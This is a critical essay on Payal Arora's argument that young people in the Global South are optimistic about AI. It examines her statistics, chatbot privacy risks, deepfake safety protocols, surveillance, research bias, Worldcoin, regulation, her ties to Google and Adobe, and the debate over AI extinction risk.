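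Her answer is a good reason to act as if things can improve, but not a reason to think that AI will improve them. Arora uses "rational optimism" to mean both a prediction and a commitment. When she says that people in the Global South see in AI a new tool against corruption and joblessness, she is making a prediction that could turn out wrong. But by "faith in ourselves", her other description of optimism, she means a commitment to keep trying, which people could maintain however bad the news about AI was.

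Arora supports the moral claim with protest movements, whose members risk their lives because they believe change is possible. But those protesters put their hope in political action, whereas the organizers of re:publica described her young optimists as "betting on new tech over institutional and cultural change". Her statement that negativity does not inspire change is also too sweeping. Fear can motivate people, and she had earlier defended leisure partly because it makes people dissatisfied.

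### Anecdotes and numbers

Ganapathy raised the complaint that nobody should base decisions on anecdotes, but she was sympathetic and invited Arora to talk about methods instead of pressing the point. Arora answered that big datasets can mislead more dangerously than small studies because their size makes them look authoritative. She said that posts scraped from X mainly represent white Western men of a certain class, and that most Wikipedia editors are men. She trusts fieldwork for understanding why people do what they do.

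This is a good defense of fieldwork and a good criticism of research based on scraped posts, but Pew did not scrape posts. It drew samples meant to represent whole populations, which is how a researcher would find out whether young Brazilians are hopeful. By Arora's own division of labor, the claim that a generation is optimistic needs numbers, because it describes what people feel and how many feel it. Her interviews can then explain the hope where it exists. She also said her team had studied hundreds of young people from Kenya to Bangladesh, which is a lot of fieldwork but can't show what percentage of young people are hopeful.

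The numbers she does use are unreliable in detail. She told BREAKER in 2019 that under 17 percent of the world's countries were liberal democracies. In 2024 she told both Applause and Siebert that it was under 7 percent, and in 2025 she told Abdelsattar it was under 14. The real share did not change this much. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates 179 countries, counted 29 liberal democracies in 2024, or 16 percent. The Economist Intelligence Unit counted 25 "full democracies" among 167 countries and territories that year, or 15 percent. Under 7 percent of the world's people lived in those 25, so her figure of under 7 percent seems to be a share of people that she mistook for a share of countries.

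Her figure of 67 countries that criminalize homosexuality matches a 2020 count of United Nations member states by ILGA World, a federation of LGBT organizations. The total has stayed in the sixties since. She also told D+C that many of these countries have the death penalty for homosexuality, but the law allows or may allow execution in only about a dozen.

Her claim that 90 percent of young people live in the Global South is close to the United Nations figure for people aged 15 to 24 in "less developed regions", which include China as well as South Korea and Singapore. The 85 percent in NEXT Conference's summary of her talk is probably the Global South's share of the whole population. In her 2026 essay, she credits figures on optimism about AI, including 83 percent in China and 39 percent in the United States, to Stanford's 2023 index, but they match the 2025 edition, which used polling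 from 2024. These slips don't overturn her argument, but the figure of 7 percent makes the West look about twice as exceptional as it is.

### Confiding in a chatbot

D+C asked Arora whether she still stood by her message of hope after a year in which a few technology owners had gained so much power. "Absolutely," she said, now giving examples about AI instead of social media. Afghan women talk to Claude or DeepSeek, learn from them and feel that someone is listening. Gay people who cannot speak to their families ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal, and it tells them they are. She believes this answer can save people from depression and suicide. She had earlier told Abdelsattar about migrant workers in the Emirates who share rooms with other men and have nobody else to tell about their day.

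These are her most direct examples of hope in AI, and also the most dangerous for the people in them. A typed question may remain on the phone and on a company's servers, and in a country that punishes homosexuality, a saved conversation could become evidence. The police may not need to ask the company for it. Arora notes that people in much of the world share devices, so a brother or husband could open the app. Families who follow a woman's taxi ride to protect her could read her messages the same way.

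Arora told D+C that a chatbot can save lives "if the essential guardrails are met on the safety and security of their data". She also said that the companies that run the big platforms do not act in the public interest and that there is no meaningful way to hold them accountable. If so, nobody can promise a gay teenager in Kampala that those guardrails are in place. The teenager may still decide that the conversation is worth the risk, and Arora is right that an outsider should not dismiss that choice. But the teenager needs to know how to delete the chat and who else might keep a copy.

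## The charge that AI ethics and regulation reflect Western fears

Arora complains that AI training data leave out most of the world, that companies test their safety rules on American cases, that scholars bend findings to fit theories of harm, and that fearful governments restrict technology they should be improving. Many AI ethicists share her complaints about data and testing, and she has practical proposals for both. She has less evidence for her complaints about scholars and governments.

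### Missing data and Californian cases

Arora told D+C that people in the Global South are largely invisible in the data behind AI. Many tools do not support their languages or understand their accents, and some villages do not appear on Google Maps. A search for pictures of African children returns mostly images of poverty, because aid agencies produced such images for decades. She told Applause that India alone has almost 20,000 dialects. In the 2011 census, people named about that many mother tongues, which officials grouped into 121 languages.

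Gaps in data can also keep people out of work. Ride-hailing companies in India need more women drivers, because many families are uneasy about a daughter or wife riding alone with a strange man. In almost two years of research, Arora found that one of the biggest obstacles for women drivers was that their maps didn't show toilets. The women wanted to see where the toilets were and whether they were clean and safe. Arora also praises the Southeast Asian company Grab, whose maps can show the driest route in the monsoon as well as the fastest.

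She proposes that communities make their own datasets. A community could use a free Creative Commons license to publish pictures showing how it wants the world to see it, and developers could train AI on them. But she also told Abdelsattar that the Global South should protect its data "like gold", and in Khaleej Times' *Bridging tech's deepest divides* (2025) she called for communities to own their data. These aims conflict, because many free licenses would let the richest companies use the pictures without paying. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has tried to avoid this by licensing its speech recordings only for uses that benefit Māori people.

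Deepfake abuse is Arora's most detailed example of a safety problem that looks different outside the United States. She told the Global Development Institute that companies usually take their "golden use cases", the standard examples they design for, from America, often from California. In 2025 she was working with Google's policy, design, privacy and security teams on a "gender AI safety protocol", standards for handling AI-generated sexual images shared without the subject's consent.

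A reporting form that works in California may fail in Mexico. A woman there may be traumatized, or afraid that her family will punish her for the dishonor, so she often asks a women's group to report the image for her. The group then struggles with the online paperwork. Some women stop halfway because the form calls them "victim-survivors", which is not how they see themselves. Arora wants standards that apply across cultures but can adapt to local partners, such as charities and cyber police. The choice of partner matters, since a gay man in a country that criminalizes homosexuality could not safely go to the police.

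Google also can't solve the problem by removing every sexual image. Arora says most intimate material online is consensual, though she gives no figure. Her example is newly married Bangladeshi couples who meet only once or twice a year because the husband works in the Gulf, and who stay intimate online in between. Software can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether a wife sent it to her husband willingly or somebody stole and posted it.

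### Surveillance of care

Arora also thinks Western critics miss the good that tracking can do. She accepts their concerns about authoritarian states and about companies that collect data without consent. But she told Applause there is a difference "between watching each other and watching over each other". When a family can follow a woman's taxi on a phone, the driver knows somebody will notice if he leaves the route. Cameras in dark streets and train stations can provide proof of harassment where courts take decades. She concludes that security makes freedom possible, because a woman who can travel safely can take a job.

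The taxi is a good example because the passenger and her family usually want the same thing, but women and their families do not always agree. Saudi Arabia's government app Absher let men give or refuse female relatives permission to travel abroad, and alerted them when the women used their passports. A father might call that care, but whether tracking protects a woman depends largely on whether she can turn it off and who sees the record. Arora did not set out such conditions in the interview.

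Cameras are easier to justify as a way to gather evidence than as a way to deter crime. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television and found a modest fall in crime overall, but no significant effect on violent crime.

### Scholars, students and funders

Arora told the Global Development Institute that some of her students come to her in anguish because their data do not fit the theories they are supposed to apply. A student might interview Vietnamese creatives who enjoy their work online, then have to explain their experience through "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that profits by collecting personal data and using it to predict and influence behavior. Students leave out the enjoyment because top marks and publication go to those who are "hyper-critical". Arora calls this manufacturing data by elimination.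 She said some students, especially in gender studies, are in therapy because they feel they are drowning in pessimism.

She admitted doing the same thing before her academic career. Think tanks she worked with passed on a funder's instruction to show that children were using public kiosks to learn chemistry and mathematics. The researchers left out the games and presented the children as needy pupils, which brought in more money.

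Her honest admission makes her account of the students more believable. But the funder wanted good news about technology, so her case shows that funding can bias findings toward optimism, just as a fashionable theory can bias them toward gloom.

Arora advises students to treat theory as a starting point and ask open questions. A researcher who asks how technology oppresses refugees has already assumed that it does, so it is better to ask how refugees use it. This is sound advice, though a researcher who asks only what people enjoy would make the opposite mistake.

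Arora goes too far when she says the most influential recent works rest far more on theory and fear than on evidence. *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known papers in AI ethics, reports an experiment in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The paper documents the same neglect of non-white faces that Arora complains about, and companies improved their systems after it came out.

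### Critics from outside the West

Many leading critics of AI also come from the regions whose optimism Arora describes. Gebru was born in Ethiopia, as was Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Dublin who published *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* in 2020. That year Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynistic labels in a widely used set of training images, and MIT withdrew it. Ulises Mejias, who developed the theory of data colonialism with the British sociologist Nick Couldry, is from Mexico.

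Venezuelans appear on both sides of the argument. Arora's 2026 essay describes Lucía, a 30-year-old Venezuelan who went to Brazil for surgery and wants to tell her story on Instagram and TikTok to give strength to other sick women. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, who label data and do other routine work behind AI. Posada, who is from Latin America, argues that the industry depends on inequality within and between countries. Both accounts can be true, because AI tools may help Lucía edit a video while someone in Caracas earns very little for training them.

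As González Senosiain explains in *The self as a mine* (2026), the Indian-born anthropologist Arjun Appadurai thinks that people's relationships, stories and profiles have become a new commodity, the "mineable self". He made the argument in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* before he lectured on it in Germany. It raises a difficulty even for Lucía's video, because a platform can profit from her genuine wish to be seen.

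Arora could reply that Birhane, Mejias and Posada work at Western universities, with Western theories and incentives. That is a fair point about institutions, but it applies equally to Arora, who is a professor in Utrecht. Where scholars were born or work doesn't settle whether their criticism is right.

Strong criticism of Arora herself is scarcer. Published reviews of *From Pessimism to Promise* are mostly friendly, and formal replies to her 2025 commentary on the privilege of pessimism are hard to find. In *Two sides of the digital coin*, a review for India's *Financial Express*, Sabnavis (2025) largely accepts her division between a suspicious West and a hopeful South. Arora says the hostility has been more personal, with some leading academics "unfriending" her because they think she helps Big Tech.

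Ganapathy, who shares Arora's wish for hopeful research, makes the most useful objection, which is that the harms of digital technology are "systematically steered processes designed to consolidate power" rather than accidents. If so, a better reporting form will help some women but won't change a business that gains from these processes.

### Colonialism, local elites and Worldcoin

Abdelsattar asked Arora whether AI trained mostly on Western data was a new form of algorithmic colonialism. She called the idea compelling and agreed that Big Tech relies on data from the Global South. But she thought the term oversimplified matters, because colonialism was never just "the West versus the Rest". Indian maharajas and African chiefs had worked with European trading companies to exploit their own people, she said, and local elites now work with technology companies in much the same way.

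This is historically accurate, but it is a weak objection to the word, because colonial rule often depended on local partners and was still colonial. She also argued that cheap, open Chinese models are spreading power more widely. That weakens the American companies, but Couldry and Mejias already treat China as a center of data colonialism alongside the United States.

Her other defense was that Big Tech can look good compared with a bad government. She said that companies lay undersea cables that African states have failed to build, and that they are the only force rich enough to refuse a ruler's demand to delete a post. They sometimes do refuse, but in 2020 Facebook agreed to censor more anti-state posts in Vietnam after its servers there went offline and the service slowed. A company with customers and equipment in a country has a lot to lose by defying its government. Arora also claimed,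 without citing a survey, that the average African is happy Big Tech is there.

In her answer about algorithmic colonialism, Arora also cited Worldcoin as an example of unethical data collection. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, which scans people's irises with a metal orb and offers them cryptocurrency. Arora said that Altman started it before OpenAI, collected data in Malaysia, the Philippines and 26 other countries, and then declared bankruptcy. But Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and Worldcoin in 2019, and the project had not gone bankrupt. It renamed itself World in 2024 and sold $135 million of its tokens to two investment firms in May 2025, six months before the interview appeared.

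Her worry about the data was still reasonable. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected from Kenyans without valid consent. Indonesia suspended the project the same month. Arora cites both countries for their optimism, but their governments had acted on the kind of fear she usually attributes to the West.

### Bans, health advice and guardrails

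Arora told Abdelsattar that "fear-based policy leads to containment" and that containment stops people from experimenting. The show notes for *Digital Optimism with Payal Arora* say she finds European strategy paternalistic and too reliant on rules such as the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. She would rather Europe built public digital services that people want to use. She told D+C that both India's public system and the planned European one pay too little attention to users, who will go back to commercial tools if the public ones are awkward to use.

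The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. But for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, it mainly imposes duties, such as using training data that suit the people and places the system will serve. This is close to what Arora asks for, although the act protects people in Europe. Binding rules are also not limited to countries that worry about AI. China, where polls find some of the greatest optimism about AI, introduced rules for generative AI in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force.

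When Abdelsattar asked whether Western regulations protect the Global South or impose Western ethics on it, Arora said that such frameworks "don't always translate". She then criticized governments in the Global South for spending heavily on building technology while hardly studying how women and marginalized people use it. That criticism is useful, but it doesn't establish that European rules have harmed anyone outside Europe, and she gave no example of a rule that had.

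D+C asked her whether harmful health advice from chatbots made strict regulation inevitable. Arora answered that people turn to chatbots because they cannot get decent care, and that in many cases AI now serves them better than public institutions do. She said governments should therefore treat its popularity as a reason to reform those institutions. Her answer explains why a ban would be cruel, but not what should happen when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Countries with too few doctors still regulate medicines, partly because patients cannot test the pills themselves.

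She does support some guardrails. She told D+C that AI tools must not prey on children, that companies must deal with deepfake abuse, and that users' data must be secure. She told Abdelsattar that platforms should impose consequences for misogyny and hate speech. She also suggested that people online should have ratings, as ride-hailing drivers do, but harassers could use such ratings to drive out the women she wants to protect.

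She mentioned her most far-reaching idea only briefly, in the Manchester interview. She said that Google, with a market share of 96 percent, is really a public space, and that the public can make demands of it accordingly. Treating Google that way would require much stronger regulation than a duty to check training data. Law can also support the kind of improvement she wants. For example, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid report that the person shown did not consent.

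### Working with Google and Adobe

Arora thinks reformers should work with people inside technology companies, who in her words range from "idiots to deep thinkers". Her Inclusive AI Lab works with Adobe on how its image tools portray people from the Global South, and with Google on deepfakes. These projects give her access that most critics lack to the teams that write the forms and choose the training pictures, and a small change by those teams could reach millions of people.

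The same access gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Angewandte's *Pessimism Is a Privilege* (2026), announcing a talk in Vienna, lists Google, Adobe, Spotify, KPMG and the design firm IDEO among her clients. An IDEO executive, Charles Hayes, wrote the foreword to *From Pessimism to Promise*. Google also likes to spread a message like hers. Capelouto's *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (2026) reports that the executive James Manyika made much the same argument, with examples from medical diagnosis and translation.

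None of this shows that companies bought her views. She was writing about leisure before the technology industry sought her out, and she says that Big Tech has too much power. But she knows from the kiosks how a funder's wishes can affect research. Her public biographies list her clients but not how much they pay or whether they can stop her from publishing. Readers most need that information when she argues that reform from inside works.

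Gebru's experience shows the limits of that approach, since employees who want reform can be overruled when it threatens an important product. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Arora mocks critics of Big Tech as hypocrites for depending on the companies they reject. In her 2026 essay, she describes asking a room of self-declared Marxists which of them used nothing from Microsoft, Apple, Google or Meta, and nobody raised a hand. The critics could answer that their dependence proves their point about monopoly.

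Arora objects to "AI for Good" partly because she thinks companies use it to avoid treating poor people as customers. She told the Global Development Institute that companies tend to build a tool first, then change the language and hand it over. According to an online summary of the 2024 book, her central question is whose good such projects serve. She prefers work with local partners, such as the flood alerts that the company FloodTags and the Philippine Red Cross produce from water sensors and social media posts. But treating people as customers has limits, because a village may need flood warnings that nobody can sell at a profit. Arora seemed to recognize this when she told Applause that companies should learn about neglected communities "for the sake of doing it".

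### The 2026 talks and human extinction

The announcements of Arora's talks suggest that her position changed little in 2026. The abstract for her March talk at Vienna's University of Applied Arts describes pessimism as a luxury for people who can afford to opt out, and says that optimism "does not deny harm". The organizers paired her with Sagal Hussein, a researcher on Eco-Marxism and state violence. In October, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), she held discussions with students and staff at the University of Cape Town about how people in the majority world adapt technology. She also listed a keynote at that month's Mozilla Festival. Mozilla (2026) introduced the festival's theme by describing technology as increasingly "centralized, extractive, and controlled", the sort of language Arora thinks scholars overuse.

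Arora's Hans Franken Lecture at Leiden dealt most directly with regulation. Leiden University's announcement gives the title as *From Pessimism to Promise: Governing AI Beyond Fear in an Unequal World* and the date as October 16, though her own list has November. The announcement describes Arora as challenging "doomsday narratives in AI".

In her main interviews and essays, however, Arora mentions human extinction as part of a bleak mood and does not argue that AI is unlikely to cause it. The publicity for her 2024 book lists extinction among the bleak headlines and says that "legitimate concerns drive these fears". Her 2026 essay describes billionaires building bunkers as "apocalypse insurance". It also cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but the editorial's reason was that such talk distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as bias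 and misinformation.

She comes closest to an argument in her remark to Applause that "if we can create it, we can also change it". This assumes the point in dispute, since researchers who fear extinction worry that people may be unable to change or stop a system more capable than they are. Hope among young people in Lagos or Jakarta is not evidence either way. Some people outside the West also share the fear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing were among the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
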